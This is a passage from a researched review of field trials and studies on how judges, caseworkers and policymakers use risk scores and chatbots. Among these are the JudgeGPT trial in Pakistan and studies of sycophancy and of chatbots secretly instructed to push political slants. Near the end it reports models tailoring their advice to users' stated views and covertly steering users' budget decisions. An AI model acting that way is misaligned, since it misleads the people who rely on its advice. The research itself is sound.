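In the first and last rows, the judge and the tool agree, so they are right or wrong together and these hearings don't affect the comparison. In the second row, the records show whether the bail that the tool recommended would have been needless. The only missing information that affects the comparison is how the defendants in the third row would have behaved without bail. The researchers can calculate the highest and lowest possible difference between judge and tool by assuming first that all of these defendants would have behaved well, then that none would have. They narrow this range with data from the hearings where the judge did see the assessment.

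The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of hearings with the assessment and 69.9 percent without it, so the advice had some influence. With the assessment, the judge was not detectably more accurate than without it, but did better than the recommendation alone, which would have produced more needless cash bail. The trial therefore found no complementarity between the judge and the tool.

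Whether the judge or the tool is preferable depends on how much harm each error does. For missed court dates, the judge alone is preferable if needless bail does at least 1.63 times as much harm as a wrong release. For violent crime, the judge alone is preferable even if needless bail does only about a third as much harm as a wrong release. Below those levels, the data don't show which is preferable. The tool alone was not shown to be preferable at any level.

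Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts behind each assessment to Llama 3, an open large language model, and asked it to decide on bail. It too would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is much weaker than the models available in late 2026, and it had only a short list of facts about each person, so the result is a poor guide to how a current model would do with the full file.

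The findings come from 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. Because the trial involved only one judge, it also can't show whether the tool was weak or the judge had little need of it. More evidence should come from a series of similar trials. *Triage Score* (2026) describes one of these trials, in four Utah counties, where judges based their decisions on the charges, a police affidavit and, if they chose to search for it online, the defendant's record.

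### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, and its courts had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 court opinions and statutes, gives the most relevant passages to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

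The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, to three groups:

- 1,197 received the chatbot and a course on using it in court work.
- 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 took the general course without the chatbot.

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments, and taught judges to check the chatbot's answers against the sources. It greatly increased their use of the chatbot. Judges who took it logged in about 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges who had the chatbot but took only the general course.

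It also changed what they used the chatbot for. They asked it to improve or summarise text more often than the generally trained judges did, and less often to answer open legal questions, where it is more likely to invent something and its answers are harder to check. Across all users, nearly 60 percent of prompts sought information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently reached a conclusion and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, the judge asked the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much guidance, so the chatbot did part of the judging even though Pakistan's judges keep the formal authority to decide.

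The main result is that courts resolved more cases, an estimated 1,848 more a year (6.3 percent) in a district with the median share of trained judges, about 20 percent. This estimate rests on a weaker comparison than the results on use, because court records count cases by district, not by judge. The researchers compared how much output changed by the end of 2024 in districts with more and fewer judges trained that spring. The judges in the other two groups did not take their courses until 2025, so they play no part in this estimate. Participation was voluntary, and districts where many judges enrolled may have been improving for other reasons, although the researchers found little sign of diverging trends before the trial.

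The size of the gain is also a reason for caution. If a fifth of a district's judges alone produced a 6.3 percent rise, each of them must have resolved over 30 percent more cases. They sent the chatbot about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks, which seems too few to account for so much extra work, even if they passed on what they learned to colleagues.

Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that quality fell. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases hardly changed, though it will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions. They also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It chose the later opinion as better in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and targeted training, and 42 percent for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they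 agreed with each other. However, the judges submitted these opinions as coursework and may have picked good ones. A clear, well-organised opinion can also still reach the wrong result.

### Arbitrary scores and automatic assignment

Two other trials addressed narrower questions. The first tested whether an applicant's outcome depends on which of two equally good models an institution uses. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they placed more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officer saw, so they could vary the score without using a model they knew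 to be worse.

A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely. This is reassuring because it means the admissions officers did not pass the models' arbitrary quirks on to applicants. But the result would look the same if the officers had ignored the scores. Every application came with a score, so the trial cannot show whether the scores helped. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no rule tied any outcome to the score. In Kentucky, where the legislature recommended leniency based on the risk category, a one-point difference in the score did change judges' decisions.

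The second question is what an agency loses when software replaces an official's judgement instead of informing it. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which had a backlog of cases against companies. Cases expire if staff take too long, and managers normally decided who handled each one. In the second half of 2023, the agency randomly assigned analysts to receive their cases either from a manager or from an algorithm that evened out workloads and prioritised cases close to expiry. Separately, a random selection of cases carried suggested completion dates. The data cover 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

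Analysts whose cases came from the algorithm were 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time than the others, who did so about 40 percent of the time. Suggested dates raised on-time completion by about 4 percentage points, mainly in cases that managers had assigned. Neither change affected fines or appeals.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the loss to what managers knew about their staff. Managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, while the algorithm had no data on which analysts wrote well or knew the mining sector. It could hardly have had such data for all of them, because the agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the program. The algorithm also imposed equal workloads, which may account for part of the loss. Letting managers amend the algorithm's list might have kept the priority for urgent cases and still used the managers' knowledge, but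 the agency did not try this.

### What separates success from no effect

Officials' extra information cannot by itself explain why the tool helped in Colorado and not in Dane County. The Colorado teams knew things the tool did not, but the Dane County judge surely did too, having conducted the hearing, while the score used only age and criminal history. To help, a tool may also need to supply information that officials would struggle to put together themselves, as the Colorado score did with years of family records. A judge can probably learn most of what the Dane County assessment uses by reading the defendant's record. This would explain the different results, but the two trials also differed in almost every other respect.

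Team discussion could also matter, because a colleague can object when someone gives a score too much weight, but none of these trials compared teams with individuals. In Colorado, the benefit to children's health did not clearly differ between larger and smaller teams, although some gaps between groups of children narrowed more with larger teams. Team size was not randomised, so that finding is tentative.

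The effect of discussion time is equally hard to isolate. The Colorado tool helped most in long discussions, but teams talk longer about difficult cases, so the difficulty of the cases may explain the result. The tool did not significantly change how long teams talked, so a manager who introduced a similar score to shorten meetings would be adopting a policy that the trial did not test.

The evidence for training is better, at least for its effect on behaviour. The Pakistani trial varied training directly, and judges without targeted training made little use of the chatbot. Workers in the Colorado trial also had training, and supervisors could still explain correctly at the end that the score summarised a family's history and not every future risk. Neither trial shows how much training improved decisions.

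Whether a tool appears to work can depend on which outcome is measured. If Grimon and Mills had measured only how closely teams followed the tool's score, they would have concluded that the tool made no difference. They would also have found no clear effect in the county's counts of new reports and removals. An agency that judges a tool by its override rate, or by the outcomes its database already records, could therefore make the wrong decision about whether to keep it.

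There is still little evidence on whether officials become complacent the longer they use a tool. In Colorado, the benefits were similar for children who entered the trial in its first three quarters, so there was no sign that over-reliance grew during about a year of use. The estimate for the last quarter was close to zero, probably because those children had only a few months of hospital records. When the trial ended in March 2022, the county made the score available for every new report, which removed the comparison group.

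## Records and interviews from agencies that use risk scores

Most agencies that use risk scores have never had a randomised comparison group, so researchers interview officials and study differences that arose without an experiment. For example, courts send similar defendants to different judges, legislatures attach new recommendations to an old score, and software faults display the wrong score. Agency records can cover years of ordinary work and far more decisions than a trial, but they leave out much of what researchers need to know.

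### The outcomes nobody sees

Court records cannot show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. This is called the selective labels problem, and random assignment helped to overcome it in the Dane County trial. Without random assignment, the simplest remedy is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. That assumption is unreliable when a judge detains someone for a reason the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness.

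*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, describes a further obstacle called the omitted payoff problem. A judge who imprisons a low-risk offender may agree that the risk is low but think that the crime deserves prison. The record shows the sentence but not the judge's aim, so a researcher who treats every departure from the score as a bad prediction may count differences of purpose as mistakes.

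### Bail judges compared with their own tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses both problems with records of 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the US, from October 2016 to March 2020. The law there lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, which limits the omitted payoff problem. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests, and recommends detention for the 16 percent of defendants with the highest score for new crime. Of these, 54 percent went free before trial anyway, while 12 percent of the defendants whom the tool would have released stayed in jail. Counting both groups as overrides gives an overall override rate of 18 percent.

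If the researchers had assumed nothing about how the detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. To narrow this range, they used the court's shift system, which gives judges a similar mix of cases although some release far more defendants than others. They worked in three steps:

1. They took all defendants at or below a given risk score. For each judge, they calculated the share released and the misconduct rate among those released. Some judges released almost everyone in the group, so almost none of their outcomes were missing. A line fitted through all the judges' results then gave an estimate of the misconduct rate if every defendant in the group had gone free.
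2. They repeated this for a range of score cutoffs, which gave the misconduct rate that the tool would have produced at different release rates.
3. They compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 85 percent of defendants with a rule that released the 85 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who agreed with the tool's ranking but was stricter or more lenient would therefore come out level with it.

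Angelova and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for chance, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it and 10 percent did better. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error. Even when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

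If the city had released only the defendants whom the tool recommended for release, 13.8 percent of them would have committed misconduct, only slightly less than the 14.7 percent if it had released everyone. The city released 83 percent of defendants, and their misconduct rate was higher, at 15.9 percent. These figures imply that only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which would make them less risky than the defendants who went free. The 9 percent is a rough estimate, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 percent would change it by about six points.

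Money bail may explain part of this odd result. The researchers counted defendants who paid bail as released and those who could not pay as detained. A risky defendant with savings could therefore go free while a safer one without savings stayed in jail, and an apparent override could reflect the defendant's ability to pay as much as the judge's opinion. The tool never recommends money bail, so some of its advantage may come from avoiding a practice that sorts defendants badly.

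### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did, at similar scores and for defendants who were similar on the facts the tool uses. Years of experience made no measurable difference, but judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better ones.

The groups differed in how they used information that the tool ignores. Judges in this city generally decide from a written report before the hearing. The hearing takes place by video and usually lasts less than five minutes. The report includes facts that do not enter the score, such as the defendant's address and any concerns a pretrial officer has noted. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to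 release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose reports listed aggravating factors, both of which did predict misconduct.

For defendants with the same risk score, the weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. The better judges more often ordered supervision, or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. The weaker judges also overreacted to alarming cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release unrelated defendants over the next four shifts, while the better judges hardly changed.

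A judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, so luck alone does not explain the differences between judges. But the researchers could not measure each judge precisely. They classed a judge as weaker only if the probability that the judge did worse than the tool was at least 90 percent, and put everyone else in the better group. That group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the tool, so the comparison is a rough guide to what skilled judges do.

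### The case for limiting overrides

These results support an argument for making judges follow the tool more often. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year in this city. They calculate that the city could release all defendants, which would free about 1,950 more people a year, and have a lower misconduct rate than it does now. The total number of offences would still rise, because more people would be free to commit them.

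A rule that required every judge to follow the tool would also prevent the most skilled judges from improving on it. A court could try to let only those judges override the tool, but the estimates for individual judges are too uncertain to identify them reliably. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every court. They suggest judges might do better if they learned to focus on the most useful facts outside the score, such as a defendant's financial resources when setting bail.

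Defenders of discretion reply that judges weigh aims the score leaves out. The law in this city forbids bail judges from doing so, and the researchers checked whether they did anyway. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to produce smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk, so weaker judges do not seem to have traded accuracy for racial fairness. These checks cannot rule out every hidden aim, and a judge who released the parent of a young child despite a slightly higher risk would still look less skilled in these records.

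The reply is stronger for sentencing, where judges may also consider what a crime deserves and whether the punishment will deter others. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 that recommends keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that judges often departed from its advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, while Black offenders received longer sentences. A judge could defend leniency towards someone with a steady job as serving a proper aim of sentencing, but not harsher treatment because of race.

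Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison, sentences were shorter, and reoffending rose slightly. The result is tentative because the simulation assumes that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended as often as released offenders with the same score. Even if the result is right, the legislature has to decide whether less imprisonment is worth some additional crime.

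A tool can also rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse advice, if its designers set the cutoff for detention too low. This may partly explain why the judge in the Dane County trial did better than the tool, which recommended needless cash bail more often. Angelova and colleagues set the tool to release the same share of defendants as each judge, so their comparison does not penalise a tool for being too harsh.

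### Advice as protection from blame

Judges may follow advice because it protects them, whether or not it is accurate. Albright interprets Kentucky's 30 to 40 percent rise in lenient decisions near the cutoff this way. Albright tested this idea against the alternative that recommendations work only by changing judges' predictions, in which case the new policy should have made no difference because judges already had the risk levels.

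However, the risk level could have been new information for judges who had previously ignored it. Albright therefore examined defendants charged with misdemeanours who had no missed court dates, pending cases, convictions or other risk factors. Any judge could see without a tool that these people were low risk. The rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

New information therefore cannot explain the whole change. The desire to share blame could, because a judge who fears becoming a moral crumple zone would value a recommendation. But the records contain no direct evidence of what judges feared. Judges may instead have treated the legislature's recommendation as an instruction, or come to agree that low-risk defendants should not have to pay for their release.

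Elections offer another way to study the effect of blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The pattern fits Albright's explanation, because an opponent can easily criticize a judge who released someone against the tool's advice if that person then commits a crime. It would also fit if the judges wanted to look tough and would have detained the same people without a tool.

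Either way, public scrutiny did not make judges use the advice better. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on laboratory findings, cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions. A judge who answers to voters may look for the decision that is easiest to defend, which does not always fit the evidence best.

### When the tool displayed the wrong score

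After Allegheny County introduced its child-protection tool, a software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the tool calculated some families' scores from incomplete histories. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far off. No agency could ethically create such errors on purpose to test how workers respond. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to compare call workers' decisions with both the scores they saw and the scores the tool should have displayed.

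When the tool flagged a family for investigation, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. Workers investigated 66 percent of flagged cases, but only 57 percent of those flagged in error. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest.

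A 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also controlled for the allegation, the month and the worker who handled the call. Workers were still more likely to investigate families whose scores were too low. Those investigations led to services or a reopened case more often, which suggests that the workers were right to be concerned.

However, workers seemed to investigate wrongly flagged families more often than similar families without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This may indicate automation bias, but the evidence covers only 41 cases. The result does not contradict the earlier finding, since workers could give mistaken flags less weight than correct ones and still give them too much.

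The workers could correct the tool because they knew what the caller had alleged and could open the county's records, where the missing history was still visible. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Newer staff may find it harder to spot a bad score, especially if they rarely open the underlying records.

The fault did not affect families at random, which limits what can be concluded from the comparison. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger than even their correct scores indicated, and workers could have responded to that danger without suspecting that the scores were wrong. Even a correct score, meaning the one the tool should have displayed, could be a poor estimate of the risk to a child.

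Workers also kept the tool from widening the racial gap in investigations. After its introduction, they investigated 62 percent of reports involving a Black child and 53 percent of other reports, a gap of nine percentage points, the same as before. If the county had investigated the same number of reports strictly by score, the gap would have been 15 points.

A tool's influence can fade as staff get used to it. Haim and Vaithianathan analysed about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 in a western US county whose software could display a risk score at morning screening meetings but not at afternoon ones. Teams with access to the score investigated slightly fewer low-risk reports, and when they did investigate, they more often chose a less intrusive procedure. Access did not change decisions about higher-risk reports, and the effects on low-risk reports shrank over time. Stevenson and Doleac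 likewise found that the Virginia tool's influence on judges declined.

### How officials explain their choices

Records rarely show why an official followed or rejected a score. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites in the US and the UK. Nine described combining a tool's output with their own judgement, five described ignoring it and one described deferring to it. Two people are counted twice because they gave two of these answers. Staff at two of the sites were not yet using their tool in everyday work, so their answers were hypothetical.

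Practitioners combined the tool with their own judgement in different ways. One said a score of 20 on a case they had decided to close "makes me think again a little bit about it". Others used a tool to decide which children to discuss first, or to guard against becoming too tolerant of neglect. One practitioner knew the tool's data were out of date, so she used it to choose priority cases and then gave partner organisations two weeks to gather current information.

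Practitioners who ignored a tool often misunderstood it. Some believed that it could not use qualitative information, although both machine-learning tools in the study used case notes. Bad experiences also led practitioners to ignore a tool. One had visited a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, only to learn that the child had died. Practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgement usually knew more about its data, and several had suggested improvements.

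In interviews, practitioners may not reveal that they defer to risk scores, and may not realize it themselves. Snow classed one practitioner as deferring. She had said that even five warning flags would not guide her decision, but when Snow described a hypothetical child with five flags whom she had met and had no concerns about, she said she would investigate immediately. Snow acknowledges that this may have been ordinary caution. Closing a worrying case because the score was low would be a clearer sign of deference, and nobody in the study described doing that.

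Practitioners may also give the answer they think their agency wants. One told Snow that managers had directed staff not to base decisions solely on the tool. The tools' designers arranged the interviews, which could have made staff more guarded or skewed the sample towards sites where the tool was working well.

Judges' accounts of their own reasoning can be unreliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Interviews are therefore more useful for learning how officials understand a tool than for measuring how much it influences them.

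### Why field records and experiments seem to disagree

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Most of the research they reviewed comes from American courts and covers only a few tools. One analysis they cite pooled 22 studies and found small reductions in imprisonment, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The increase in lenient bail in Kentucky also seems more than modest. A prediction may have little influence alone but much more when a legislature attaches a recommendation to it.

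Officials who often override a tool may still have automation bias, because an override rate does not measure what they do when the tool is wrong. The Allegheny fault is better evidence because researchers knew which scores were wrong, and even there workers may have given mistaken flags too much weight.

The type of task also matters. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova point out that much of the research on automation bias concerns cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control rooms, where a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, which are bound to be wrong sometimes. People tend to lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and officials who use risk scores will see many. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of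 accuracy. This is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a person who later commits misconduct than to one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

Officials often have information that the tool lacks, unlike many participants in experiments. Experience of doing the job without a tool may also make it easier for officials to disagree with one.

Not all experiments with risk scores show strong deference, either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. Most participants in the Dutch school studies also disregarded the scores. Field records differ most from experiments on tasks that do not involve risk scores.

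The field evidence that comes closest to showing deference involves officials who had practical or political reasons not to disagree with the tool. Allegheny's call workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case, and judges seeking re-election risked public blame if they released someone against the tool's advice. An agency looking for automation bias could start with decisions like these and check whether officials still override the tool when they have good evidence that it is wrong.

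## How chatbot advice affects officials' deliberation

A chatbot's answer is harder for an official to override than a risk score, because it influences the official through many small choices about which facts to include, how to describe the problem and which options to list.

Suppose a health minister has to decide what to do with several small maternity units, and an adviser asks a chatbot for a briefing. The chatbot writes that large units have fewer complications per birth, that the small units lose money, and that the minister could close all of them, close half or keep them open. All of this is true, but the briefing leaves out how far women would have to travel and the option of having midwives run the small units for low-risk births. The minister weighs the three options and closes half the units. The chatbot made no recommendation for anyone to follow or override, but its briefing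 influenced the outcome. Human advisers write slanted briefings too, but a minister usually knows who they are and what they tend to favour.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 people in US federal politics between February and April 2026. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27 percent said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. Six in ten said they use AI at least once a day. Their most common uses were background research (42 percent), writing and editing (40 percent) and brainstorming (34 percent). Daily use was more common among Republicans (69 percent) than Democrats (57 percent).

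Axios describes the respondents as policymakers and senior staff, but Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) also lists "key opinion formers", so some may hold no public office. The main question was also so broad that respondents could say AI informs their view whether they took their whole position from a chatbot or used one to find a report.

Federal judges seem to use AI less often. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60 percent of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 percent did so weekly or daily. They used specialised legal research tools more than general chatbots. A third of respondents let their staff use AI, 20 percent forbade it, and 24 percent had no official policy.

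The low response rate makes these figures uncertain. About 25 judges reported using AI at least weekly, which is 22 percent of those who replied but only 5 percent of those the researchers asked. Judges also vary in how much they know about their staff's use of AI, and a judge who never uses a chatbot may still rely on a memo that a clerk researched with one.

*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes how AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, used freedom of information requests to ask for chatbot prompts that the German chancellor and two ministers had written in their official roles. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in that role. But Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with them, mainly Anthropic's Claude, to structure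 his thoughts. He gives the chatbot loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. The ministry may count only formal use, but a minister's thinking affects what the ministry does even when he does that thinking outside his official role.

The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, and the chancellery had missed its deadline by the time AlgorithmWatch published. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven prompts written by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. In one, he asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

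Surveys can measure how common chatbots are, but they can't show what a chatbot left out or whether the official would otherwise have decided differently. Respondents can report only the influence they noticed, and Green and Chen's participants did not notice how risk scores had changed their decisions. Researchers were able to read officials' prompts in the Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT, but they rarely get that access.

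### How models change their answers

Researchers can test a model by changing a detail that should not affect its answer. AlgorithmWatch did this with prompts of the kind officials might write. In one test, a model answered two emails asking what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supports. Its answer was strong regulation when writing to the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, but caution when writing to the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right chancellor. Both answers gave medium confidence, although both emails had asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty.

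AlgorithmWatch presents this as the effect of switching the politician, but the emails also stated different views. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, while Merz's office wrote that it worried about the burden on companies. The model's instructions were to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so it may have responded to the stated views rather than the names. This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy, and it would still be a problem for real advisers, because their requests often reveal what the minister hopes to hear.

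The tests were small, and AlgorithmWatch does not claim to have measured how often such reversals happen. In some similar tests, the answer stayed the same, or the model flagged the prompt as a request to support a particular position.

Another test changed only the stated source of an argument for nuclear power. A model rated the argument 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic research institute in Zurich, but 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that the foundation was unlikely to hold such a view. Many people would draw the opposite conclusion, that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent.

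Loi (2026) calls this coherence bias in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*. Loi accepts that models may consider sources, because a speaker's identity is evidence when nobody can check the claim directly. A model could reasonably lower the rating if the quotation might be fake. An official who knows that the quotation is genuine could tell the model so, but would first have to realise that the model might doubt it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related case in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek agreed less with some statements about Taiwan's sovereignty when researchers attributed them to a Chinese model.

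The wording of a probability can also change a model's advice. A 60 percent chance that a treatment will work is the same as a 40 percent chance that it will not. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, careers and legal disputes, and described the odds in each one both ways. They asked seven models to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to a proposed action. The answer changed in 32 percent of the pairs, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6 percent. In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" when given the chance of success and "no" when given the chance of failure. The share of pairs in which the answer changed ranged from 22 percent for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 63 percent for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model.

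These scenarios involved personal choices, such as whether to accept a treatment or make an investment. The same effect could matter in government, where an official may commission more work after hearing "uncertain" but end the discussion after hearing "no".

### Different vendors, different readings

An agency that changes its chatbot supplier may also change what its staff notice in a document. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models score how strongly each of 91 laws and other policy documents matched each item on the same checklist. The checklist had 31 items, grouped into five policy areas such as national security and civil rights. The researchers also tested their method on 883 more documents.

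*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026) describes how chatbots from different vendors interpret the same policies. In nearly two thirds of cases, xAI's Grok gave more than 70 percent of the total weight to a single policy area. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to find that a policy had several aims. For example, all three chatbots classed a Biden administration rule, since revoked, on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems as a national security document. When they worked through the checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified the rule's requirements on cybersecurity, compliance and audits, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. An adviser who used only Grok could therefore write an accurate briefing that left out the audit requirements.

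It is less clear which reading is best. Carvão and colleagues compared the chatbots with their own scoring method, which measures how closely passages in a document resemble each item in meaning. That method gives most items middling scores, partly for technical reasons, so it may make a document look more varied than it is. A chatbot that ignores a minor clause may be right to do so. The researchers also cannot say whether the differences come from training, the vendors' hidden instructions or chance, and an update could change them.

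Models can also misstate why a government wants a law. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six models to write the official justification for each of 15 Romanian legislative proposals. A language model then compared the results with the real justifications. The best models scored above 4.6 out of 5 for overall similarity. All the models did well on routine texts, such as laws that carry out EU directives, but for politically unusual proposals they produced plausible reasons with no basis in the real justifications. Legislators are likely to need the most help with these unusual proposals. The sample was small, and the study measured how closely the models matched the government's stated reasons, not whether they gave good advice.

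### Does flattery change decisions?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether people act on slanted chatbot answers, in an experiment with 1,510 American adults. Each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after chatting for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

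Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62 percent of the considerations it raised, on average, supported the participant's leaning. But talking to it moved people away from that leaning. The gap in final choices between people who started out leaning in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller when they talked to the chatbot than when they decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the gap to grow.

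The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one did. It did not detectably widen the gap compared with no chatbot, probably because even a flattering answer contains facts and objections that the person had not considered. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. On tasks without one, it made people more confident, but nobody can say whether they made better decisions.

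These results make sycophancy less worrying than tests of models alone would suggest, at least for people who are new to a problem. Participants in the experiment had no public position to defend, whereas a minister who has defended a policy for years might ask a chatbot only for supporting arguments.

### When the model has a slant of its own

A chatbot with a political slant pushes every user in the same direction, unlike a sycophantic one, which favours whatever each user already thinks. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on such slants with 299 Republicans and Democrats. Participants played a city mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They drafted a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and revised it. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots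 to favour liberal or conservative positions.

Participants moved towards the chatbot's politics even when these conflicted with their own. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot gave education 5.7 percentage points less of the budget and veterans' services 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot gave public safety 6.6 points less and education 5.0 points more. Just over half of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, but this made no detectable difference to how far they moved, though the sample may have been too small to show one.

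The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative chatbot emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised equality and vulnerable residents. A fact-checker could approve both conversations, as with the maternity briefing.

The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, with strong instructions to take a side, so the effects are probably larger than those of an ordinary commercial chatbot. The participants also had no staff, opposition or voters to challenge their budgets. However, any supplier or agency could add the few lines of hidden instructions that produced the slant.

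### Chatbots as a check on human error

A chatbot can also correct an official's reasoning. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, tested this on 3,793 British and American adults in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). The table compares people who had no chatbot with people who had to message one at least once before answering.

| Error | What the test measured | Effect without chatbot | Effect with chatbot |
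|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | How much a larger non-refundable payment raised the share who kept a worse meeting room | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | How much one unlucky trip raised the share who switched to a less reliable route | 32 points | 10 points |
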